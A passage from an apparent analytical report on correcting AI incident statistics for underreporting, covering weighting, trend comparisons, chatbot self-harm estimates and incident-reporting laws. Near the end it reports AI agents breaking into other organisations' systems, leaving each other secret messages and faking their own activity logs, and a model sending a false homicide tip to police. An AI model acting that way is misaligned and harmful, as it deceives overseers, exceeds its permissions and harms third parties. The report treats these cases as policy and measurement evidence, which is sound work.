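The solution is *c* = 1, which means 160 deployers with an incident ignored the first letter. Adding the 40 that answered it gives 200 out of 1,000, the true rate of 20%.

The method depends on an assumption that no amount of data from the letters can test. Miao and colleagues consider it plausible when the reason for silence, such as stigma, stays the same between attempts and the attempts are close together. Suppose the reminder threatens a fine, and deployers with an incident become as likely to answer it as the others. Then 80 deployers with an incident reply instead of 32, and the same calculation gives 35% instead of 20%. A regulator using this method should make the second letter as similar to the first as possible, even though a threat would probably bring in more replies.

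### Do silent deployers resemble late ones?

The closest parallel is a survey of employers, since the respondents are organisations with paperwork and lawyers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates monthly job growth before every employer in its sample has reported. According to *Imputing for Late Reporting in the U.S. Current Employment Statistics Survey*, the bureau treated employers that reported late or not at all as though they grew at the same rate as early ones. This gave an estimate of 215,000 new jobs for November 2005, which the bureau raised to 305,000 a month later.

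Employers that report late can also differ from other employers. Government employers often report late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*, and revisions to government jobs, many of them in schools, made up nearly half of the unusually large revisions for May and June 2025. A statistician who used late reporters to represent employers that never report would be assuming that those employers were disproportionately schools.

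Dixon and Tucker's *Using Quantile Regression to Model Revisions Due To Late Reporting* uses a separate quarterly census of employment to study the bias in job statistics from employers that report late or not at all. Nobody keeps a similar census of AI incidents, so this bias is harder to check in incident data.

The little evidence about AI deployers suggests that those who don't report an incident aren't just slow to report it, since Chincholikar and Chawla found no more disclosures when they searched a second year of company filings. But they had only seven disclosures, and companies write these filings for investors, so a safety regulator might see a different pattern.

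Whether late reporters can stand in for silent ones probably depends on the reason for the delay. A small hospital with one overworked compliance officer may reply late, and an even smaller one may never reply. In that case, late hospitals are a fair guide to silent ones. But a company that stays silent on its lawyers' advice has little in common with one that missed a deadline. Some deployers also reply promptly but wrongly, honestly reporting zero because they keep no records of AI errors, and reminders won't correct those reports.

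The comparison hardly applies to public databases. Nobody has written to the deployers asking them to report, and a late entry usually means that a journalist, a court or an editor like Atherton took a long time to find the case, so the delay is weak evidence of how willing the deployer was to report it.

### Why more reports need not reduce the bias

A bigger database seems as if it should be a more representative one. Meng's error formula shows when this is wrong:

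$$\text{average among reports} - \text{true average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the share of all cases that the analyst observes, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across all cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcome and being observed. The formula is exact for any set of cases, however they came to be reported, as long as the recorded values are accurate.

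In the earlier example of AI scribes, hospitals reported 45 of 90 minor errors and one of 10 serious ones, so *f* is 0.46 and √((1−*f*)/*f*) is 1.08. The outcome is 1 for a serious error and 0 for a minor one, which makes *σ* 0.3. The correlation between being reported and being serious is −0.24. Multiplying the three gives −0.078, so serious errors' share of the reports, 2.2%, is 7.8 percentage points below their true share of 10%.

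In a random sample, *ρ* is close to zero and gets closer as the population grows. If people or companies choose whether to report, it can stay the same however large the population is, and even a tiny correlation does enormous damage. Meng calculates the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate, which is at most about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

With half the population observed and a correlation of 0.05, the data are equivalent to 400 random answers. For the 2016 US electorate, this means 115 million answers would be no better than 400 random ones. The correlation for Trump voters in a large survey that year was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would also be equivalent to about 400 random answers.

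A growing database can keep the same bias because *ρ* may strengthen as *f* rises. Suppose there are 900 minor incidents and 100 serious ones, and a database contains 20% of the minor ones and 5% of the serious ones. It has 185 reports, of which 2.7% are serious. Its staff then double both rates, to 40% and 10%. The database now has 370 reports, and still only 2.7% are serious. The square root in the formula has fallen from 2.10 to 1.30, but the correlation has strengthened from −0.12 to −0.19, which cancels the gain. The usual margin of error has shrunk from 2.3 points to 1.7, so the analyst is more confident in an estimate of 2.7% when the true share is 10%. AIM's growth of a third in seven months is therefore no evidence that it has become more representative.

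Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, measured the effect during the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing surveys with official vaccination records. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 points in May 2021. In April it was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. An Axios-Ipsos panel with about 1,000 responses per round gave 95% ranges that included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

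Weighting did not fix the big vaccination surveys. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and sex but not for education or race, which explains part of its error. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey did adjust for education and race, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. It is the best counterexample to the Xbox polls. Both had huge samples and reasonable weights, but the Xbox researchers knew how their respondents had voted before, and past votes predict current votes far better than any ordinary demographic trait predicts vaccination.

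A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that the formula does not directly apply to surveys in which some answers are wrong. The calculated correlation then reflects both wrong answers and unrepresentative respondents, so a rise in it does not prove that the sample has become more biased. The objection matters for AI incidents because databases contain many errors, and a mislabelled report with a weight of 20 counts as 20 mislabelled incidents. For example, AIM's language models can label a prediction as an incident, and Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins within two months.

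The formula is also limited to averages, such as the share of incidents that are serious, and does not cover totals. It depends on *f*, which pollsters know because the size of the electorate is public, but which is one of the main unknowns for an incident database.

### A worked example with three groups

A hypothetical analyst wants to estimate last month's incident rate for chatbots. Group A uses them in English for everyday questions, group B uses them in hospitals, and group C uses them in languages that few journalists or editors read. The analyst has removed duplicates, used each group's past delays to estimate the share of its reports that have arrived, and obtained the reporting probabilities from outside studies.

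| Group | Sessions (millions) | Reports so far | Share arrived | Eventual reports | Reporting probability | Incidents | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 160 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.5 | 400 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.2 | 200 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.05 | 400 | 10 |
| All | 160 | 180 | | 260 | | 1,000 | 6.25 |

The raw rate is 180 reports divided by 160 million sessions, or 1.125 per million. Dividing each group's reports by the share that has arrived raises the total to 260 and the rate to 1.625. Dividing again by the reporting probabilities raises the total to 1,000 and the rate to 6.25. Most of the increase comes from incidents that will never be reported rather than from late reports.

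The correction also changes which group looks most dangerous. Group A has 89% of the reports but only 40% of the estimated incidents. Its raw rate is 1.6 per million, compared with 0.25 for group C. After correction, the rates are 4 for A and 10 for C. A company that relied on the raw counts would assign safety staff to group A when group C needed them more.

This result depends entirely on the reporting probabilities. If the analyst knew only that 180 of 1,000 incidents were on file, group A's share could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the missing 820 were in A, to 98%, if all of them were. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating such bounds for AI incident databases. The bounds widen as the unreported share grows.

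Incidents in a group don't all need to have the same reporting probability. If hospitals report a third of minor errors and almost no serious ones, dividing by the correct average of 0.2 still gives the right total for group B. But it gives the wrong mix of minor and serious errors, and the total will also be wrong if the reporting probability was estimated from minor errors only.

### Which uncertainty matters most

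Incidents happen partly by chance, so another month with the same underlying rate would bring a different number of reports. The usual assumption is that a count's variance equals the count itself, as in a Poisson distribution. Weighting magnifies this random error, because each report's weight is squared:

$$\text{variance} = \sum_g w_g^2 R_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{1}{F_g \, p_g}$$

As before, *R* is the number of reports so far, *F* is the share that has arrived and *p* is the reporting probability. Each report counts as 2.5 incidents in group A, 20 in B and 40 in C.

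| Group | Weight | Reports | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 160 | 1,000 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 4,000 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 16,000 |
| All | | 180 | 21,000 |

The standard error is the square root of 21,000, or about 145 incidents, which gives a 95% range of 4.5 to 8.0 per million around the estimate of 6.25. Group C's ten reports account for three-quarters of the variance, while group A's 160 reports account for less than 5%.

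Suppose the study that estimated group C's reporting probability was small, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. At 0.02, the 20 eventual reports represent 1,000 incidents, and the overall rate is 10 per million. At 0.10, they represent 200 incidents, and the overall rate is 5 per million.

| Source of uncertainty | Range for the overall rate, per million |
|---|---|
| Random count error only | 4.5 to 8.0 |
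| Group C's reporting probability only | 5 to 10 |
| Both together | 3.8 to 14.0 |

Uncertainty about Group C's reporting probability is a bigger problem than random error, though with one month of data the two are close in size. With ten times as many sessions and reports, the range from random error shrinks to between 5.7 and 6.8, while the range from the reporting probability is still 5 to 10.

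These figures probably understate the uncertainty. The 95% range assumes a bell curve, which is a rough fit for ten reports. A count of ten is consistent with a true average from about 5 to 18, so group C could have between roughly 190 and 740 incidents even if its reporting probability were exactly 0.05. One viral story can also prompt several people to report similar incidents, which makes counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. The calculation also treats the shares of reports that have arrived as known, but a hospital delay curve could easily be wrong.

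Some conclusions are less sensitive to group C's reporting probability than the incident rate itself. Across the whole range for that probability, group A's estimated share of incidents runs from 25% to 50%, well below the 89% in the raw reports. Group C's estimated rate also stays above group A's, but at a reporting probability of 0.10 the rates are only 5 and 4 per million, and random error could easily reverse their order.

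Better information about reporting helps most for the groups that report least often. If the analyst puts group A's reporting probability at 0.50 and the true value is 0.47, the overall incident rate should be 6.4 instead of 6.25. If group C's reporting probability is also three points too high, and group A's is correct, the overall rate should be 10. An analyst with money for only one audit should therefore audit group C, even though it supplied only ten of the 180 reports.

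## The case for comparing trends instead of levels

In the example with three groups of chatbot users, the reporting probability for group C could have been anywhere from 2% to 10%, so its incident rate was uncertain by a factor of five. Suppose group C's eventual reports rise from 20 one month to 40 the next, while its use of chatbots stays the same. Incidents rose from 1,000 to 2,000 if the reporting probability is 2%, or from 200 to 400 if it is 10%. They doubled in both cases, so the analyst can report the trend without knowing which probability is right.

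Let *R* be the eventual reports for a period, *E* the exposure, *λ* the incident rate and *p* the reporting probability. Comparing period 2 with period 1 gives

$$\frac{R_2/E_2}{R_1/E_1} = \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1} \times \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

The left side is the change in the reported rate, which the analyst can calculate. If *p* is the same in both periods, the last fraction is 1 and the reported rate changes by the same factor as the true rate. Other constant errors cancel too. For example, the ratio is unaffected by an exposure estimate that is 30% too high in both years, or by a database that lists every incident twice.

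If *p* changes, the ratio misleads:

| | Incidents per million uses | Reporting probability | Reports per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Year 2, if risk doubles | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Year 2, if reporting doubles | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Year 2, if risk doubles and reporting halves | 20 | 5% | 1 |

An analyst who sees only the last column can't tell whether risk or reporting doubled, and would miss the doubling of risk in the bottom row. The Google searches that Abraham and colleagues track can't fully separate risk from reporting, because people also search more when there is more harm to read about.

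### What epidemiologists know about constant underreporting

*Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks* (White and Pagano, 2010) proved the same result for the reproductive number, the average number of people each patient infects at the start of an outbreak. Suppose cases double with each round of infection, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. If doctors report 10% of them, the counts are 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the estimate is still 2. If reporting jumps from 10% to 50% after the second round, the counts are 10, 20, 200 and 400, and the standard estimate rises to 2.7. If reporting falls from 50% to 10% instead, the estimate drops to about 1.2.

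They also tested this on a swine flu outbreak in La Gloria, Mexico. The cases reported in the first 16 days gave a reproductive number of 1.41. Correcting for a constant rate of underreporting barely changed it. When they assumed that reporting had risen from 40% to 90%, the estimate fell to between 1.05 and 1.29, depending on how many villagers had been infected. An outbreak stops growing at 1, so at the lowest estimate this one would have been barely growing.

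Even when underreporting is constant, it leaves less data for estimating a trend. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* warns that the usual uncertainty ranges are too narrow when many cases are missing, even if the estimate is unbiased. The same problem affects small counts of AI incidents. If reports rise from 10 to 20 with no change in use, the 95% range for the true change in the incident rate runs from a slight fall to a fourfold increase.

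Reporting also varies in practice. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* found that it varied during that epidemic. But trends can be useful even if *p* isn't constant. Suppose the reported rate quadruples, and the analyst is confident that *p* changed by no more than a factor of two in either direction. The true rate then rose by a factor of between two and eight. If the reported rate rises by only 50%, the true change could be anything from a 25% fall to a tripling. Comparing trends therefore works best for large changes.

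### When the mix of users changes

The overall share of incidents that are reported can change even if the share within each group stays constant. In the earlier example, half of group A's incidents and a twentieth of group C's are eventually reported. Suppose group C's use grows from 40 million to 100 million sessions, while group A's stays at 100 million and neither group's incident rate changes.

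| Groups A and C together | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 140 million | 200 million |
| Incidents | 800 | 1,400 |
| Eventual reports | 220 | 250 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Reports per million sessions | 1.6 | 1.25 |

The reported rate falls by a fifth while the true rate rises by more than a fifth, because a larger share of use is now in the group whose incidents rarely get reported. Comparing each group with itself over time avoids this problem, but the analyst needs separate usage figures for each group. The problem matters for AI because AI use is spreading into countries and jobs that databases cover poorly.

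### A framework built on trends

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework around trends because they consider levels too sensitive to reporting bias. The analyst starts by asking how many harmful events happen per period among specific subjects with a specific opportunity for harm. They call this question format SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available:

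1. A direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash records.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range is too wide.

Incident databases provide only a minimum, since true harm can't be lower than the harm already on record. Confidence in the result is limited by the weaker of the two estimates. Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the change in harm per exposure, which places the question in one of four categories:

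| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: continue what works |

If the evidence can't establish both directions, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Self-driving cars are one of the easier cases. Companies must report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator. Its records contain 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, which puts the cars in the "mitigating" category.

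Mengesha and colleagues gave no classification for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Verizon's yearly breach reports recorded 117 breaches at large financial organisations in one period and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall at large firms to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. An analyst who assumed constant reporting would have concluded that breaches at large firms had more than halved.

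### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case is the number of conversations each year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and gets a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

Databases were a poor guide to the trend. AIID's matching entries covered two harmful conversations in 2024 and more than 10,000 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of that increase, and one of them was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Much of the apparent increase therefore came from OpenAI publishing that figure.

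Mengesha and colleagues used data from the platforms instead:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide (140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025) and filled in the other months.
2. They assumed that 18% were in the United States, then scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
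3. They assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week.
4. They assumed that chatbots gave an undesirable reply in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
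| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The arithmetic holds up. Weekly users averaged roughly 54 million in 2024, and 0.15% of that over 52 weeks is 4.2 million conversations. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 12.4 million. (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

Harmful conversations increased, but conversations seeking support increased faster, so the classification is "mitigating". The annual totals don't show that, on the same assumptions, harmful conversations peaked at about 650,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

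### Where the 58.6% comes from

They gave "mitigating" a probability of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. To calculate these, they assumed that each harm total could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. A computer then drew thousands of random values from these ranges and classified each result. The change in harm per exposure is measured on a logarithmic scale:

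$$\ln\frac{H_2/H_1}{E_2/E_1} = \ln\frac{4/2.4}{12/4} \approx -0.59$$

Here *H* is harm and *E* is exposure. The standard deviation of the random results is about 0.58, so the estimate is only one standard deviation below zero. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in 14% and changes by no more than about 5% in the rest.

The published figures are lower because of a final adjustment. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the remaining 69% or so as classifiable. It then divides that 69% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the original proportions, which gives about 59% and 10%. This is a cautious way to present weak evidence, but readers could easily mistake the published 58.6% for the chance that harm per conversation fell, which is about 82% on the model's assumptions.

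### Do OpenAI's figures support the trend?

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called this an initial estimate that might change materially. Such conversations are so rare that software can't find a useful share of them without some false alarms.

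The figure scales both totals equally, so it doesn't affect harm per conversation. If the true share were 0.05%, there would be a third as many conversations and a third as many harmful ones, and the proportion that are harmful would still fall from 60% to 33%.

This assumes the 0.15% stayed constant for two years, although OpenAI had published it only once. Deepfake Watch reported that Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, criticised the company for giving no earlier rates for comparison. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* also called for updated figures to show whether the harms had become less common. Still, exposure very probably rose, because the share of users would have had to fall by two-thirds to cancel the growth in exposure.

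The user numbers look too high. They imply about 153 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in December 2025. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 36% of US adults, or about 94 million people, had used ChatGPT in the past week. Teenagers can't account for a gap of nearly 60 million. But if the overcount was about the same in both years, it also cancels when the years are compared.

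Comparing trends does not cancel errors in the assumed fall in undesirable replies, from 60% to 20% to 8%, and the whole improvement depends on that fall. OpenAI measured replies in conversations it chose because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Applying those rates to every relevant conversation probably makes the totals far too high, so 4 million is not a reliable estimate of harmful conversations in 2025.

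Difficult tests can also exaggerate progress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI built some of its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 10% of conversations, but not the same ones. On a test made only from the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails far less often, even though the new one is no safer overall.

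The improvement between August and October 2025 has reasonable support. On OpenAI's main self-harm test, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. On two other tests it fell by 44% and 47%, and OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real conversations. The assumed drop from 20% to 8% is consistent with most of these.

The earlier drop from 60% to 20% is much harder to defend. heise's *ChatGPT* pointed out that OpenAI had compared its October model with different predecessors on different measures. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, the older model behind the 60% figure, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers. A drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%.

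Suppose the rate of undesirable replies stayed the same until October 2025 and then fell by 52%. About 36% of the year's conversations took place in the last three months, so harm per conversation would be 19% lower in 2025 than in 2024, instead of 44% lower. With the same uncertainty factors, the classification becomes about 72% "unclassifiable", 18% "mitigating" and 10% "escalating". Replies probably improved, but the evidence for a large improvement between the two years is weak.

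### Extending one company's data to every chatbot

By the end of 2025, close to 40% of the estimated conversations were on platforms other than ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues had no comparable data for these platforms and assumed that the users and replies there resembled ChatGPT's. They point out that any error in this assumption mattered more as ChatGPT's share fell.

The simplest check is to assume that the other chatbots did not improve at all. The 2025 total then rises from 4 million harmful conversations to about 5.4 million, and harm per conversation falls by a bit over a quarter. The trend would therefore still be downward if the figures for ChatGPT itself were right.

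The trend may not apply to the people most at risk. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, and some involved companion services such as Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with users. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 7% of adults under 30 used Character.AI, compared with 1% of those aged 50 and over. The survey did not include anyone under 18. Harmful replies could fall on ChatGPT while rising on a companion service, and the combined total would hide the rise because ChatGPT has many more users.

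The estimate also counts someone who uses ChatGPT and Gemini in the same week as two users. Its 243 million weekly users would be over 90% of US adults, but Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that about half used chatbots at all in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. If more people began using several chatbots, part of the growth in exposure came from counting the same people more than once.

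Testing every chatbot in the same way would help. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* describes a study from October 2024 that asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Repeating the study every year would show whether the other companies' models had improved along with OpenAI's. However, a direct answer to a question about suicide statistics isn't necessarily harmful.

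### An insurance index of incidents and use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, applied the same idea to generative AI as a whole. They wanted a measure like road deaths per mile driven. No single source provides one for AI, so they combined several series into an index of incidents and another of use, setting each series to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: relevant AIID incidents, lawsuits, OpenAI's content moderation and abuse reports, and Anthropic's account bans and abuse reports. The usage index covers ChatGPT's and Gemini's users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Company spending counts twice to balance the consumer measures.

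By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80%.

Trout and colleagues tested this by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception left out both AIID and the lawsuits, so the incident index contained only the companies' own figures. In that case the ratio rose to 145.8, which they attribute to missing data for 2023. The exception also means that the fall depends on having AIID or the lawsuits in the index.

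Trout and colleagues suspect that the most important series has a bias the tests can't detect. As AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering incidents that would once have been news. More public attention increases reporting, but Trout and colleagues think growing underreporting heavily outweighs this effect. This is plausible because AIID depends on a few prolific contributors, who can't submit 19 times as many reports just because people use AI 19 times as much.

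If the index consisted only of public reports, a drop in the reporting probability from 10% to 2% would explain the whole 80% fall. A drop from 10% to 5% would leave a real improvement of about 61%.

The companies' figures have a different problem, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations, and its totals include misuse it stopped before any harm occurred. Both tend to make the incident index rise too fast, which would hide real progress. Policy changes can also distort the counts. OpenAI removed a large number of shared links in 2024 when it dropped a feature, and those removals made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues left them out. Including them would have made moderation appear to fall sharply in 2025 for reasons unrelated to safety.

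They also acknowledge that three yearly values are too few to establish a statistical trend, and that the incident index mixes actual harms, prevented misuse and unproven legal claims. Most of the usage measures cover consumers, but the insurers are mainly interested in businesses, which have reasons to keep their failures private.

Only one of their comparisons uses incidents and usage from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation and abuse figures rose by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by 12.5%. The combined index fell by an average of about 56% a year. OpenAI may have made more progress than 12.5% suggests if it also got better at detecting violations, but these totals don't show how much its detection improved.

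## The case for direct measurement: legal duties, platform data and audits

Weighting requires knowing each group's reporting probability, and comparing trends requires that probability to stay steady. Reports don't show either, so analysts usually have to make assumptions. Supporters of direct measurement would rather replace these assumptions with data. Governments can require companies to report incidents, auditors can visit deployers that have reported nothing, and platforms can search random samples of their own conversations.

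The best argument for this approach is that a little information about silent groups can be more useful than many extra reports from everyone else, as with group C in the earlier chatbot example.

Better records would also supply facts that statistical correction cannot recover. New York's new reporting form, for example, must include the date of the incident. More than half of the records that Allmendinger and colleagues merged had no starting date for the harm.

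### What companies have to report

The main new duties fall on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53 was the first US law to impose them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three types of "critical safety incident" that developers must report in California. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which a California State Assembly committee analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

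The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same list. Like California's law, it also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour. New York's provision applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A code of practice, which most large developers have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.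 The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI, and defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits or controls.

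| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No routine sharing of lessons across the industry |
| California (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary, first due 1 January 2027 |
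| New York (in force from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours from having good reason to believe an incident occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2028 |
| US federal guidance (October 2026) | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, voluntarily | Control incidents and near misses | None in law | Whatever companies choose to share |

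Federal practice may soon become stricter. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that in October a new White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. In early November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

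Outside analysts will see little of what the states collect. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts the reports from public records requests, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes a similar exemption in California. California's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, nobody outside government will be able to check whether a particular incident is also in AIID or calculate a rate for a particular company.

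New York is at least building a list of who should report. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must register by 1 January. The list partly solves the missing-register problem, since the state will know which large developers have sent nothing. However, a developer with no incidents doesn't have to say so, so the state still won't know whether a developer that sent nothing had no incidents or didn't report them. Large developers will also have to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but those summaries are not incident counts.

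These duties also leave out most of what AIID and AIM record. If a hospital's AI scribe falsely notes that a patient has a drug habit, the hospital doesn't have to report it under these laws because it is a deployer. Even if the scribe's developer were covered, the error would be far below either state's threshold. New York's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that such a threshold can't account for the risks from agents, which depend on how much freedom and which tools people give them. It also points out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble observing incidents at all.

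A short deadline won't necessarily make the data prompt, either. Claude sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Even a 72-hour deadline would have started only in late September. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that California's 15-day deadline also runs from discovery. An analyst correcting for reporting delays would therefore still need to know how long incidents take to detect, which depends on how hard companies look for them.

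### One break-in under four sets of rules

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of a billion dollars in damage.

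The rule on deception makes it less obvious whether OpenAI had to report. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. New York's exception for tests designed to provoke deception of the developer might not apply, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test that does not seem to have had that purpose. But a prosecutor would still have to show that the faked logs demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set a number for "materially", so two careful officials could disagree.

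| Rules | Treatment of the break-in |
|---|---|
| EU | OpenAI notified the authorities |
| California | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York | Not yet in force; the deception rule would have been open to argument |
| US federal guidance | Appears to fit the definition of a control incident, but the guidance came out only in October and is voluntary |

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which describes OpenAI's notification to the EU, warns that future incidents could reveal important safety failures without triggering any duty to report. Even the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident.

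The break-in could appear in a European incident count but not in California's. Mission Local notes that SB 53 also didn't cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a case in May in which OpenAI agents reportedly hijacked a German website. California's first summary could list no incidents for a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems. A count of zero might be correct under the law, but it would be a poor estimate of how often models escape control. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

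GovAI recommends expanding mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would make the data much more useful but harder to compare with earlier years. If California lowered its reporting threshold in 2027 and the count rose from zero to 40, some people would probably say that AI had suddenly become dangerous. The state could keep the counts comparable by publishing the 2027 figure under both the old and new thresholds.

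### Do legal duties produce complete reports?

Medicine has decades of experience with this problem. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared official reports of drug side effects with more thorough records. The median study found that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

If 82% of cases are missing, each report represents between five and six cases, but if 98% are missing, each represents 50. A regulator that has 100 reports and doesn't know where its own system falls between those two rates could have anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 cases.

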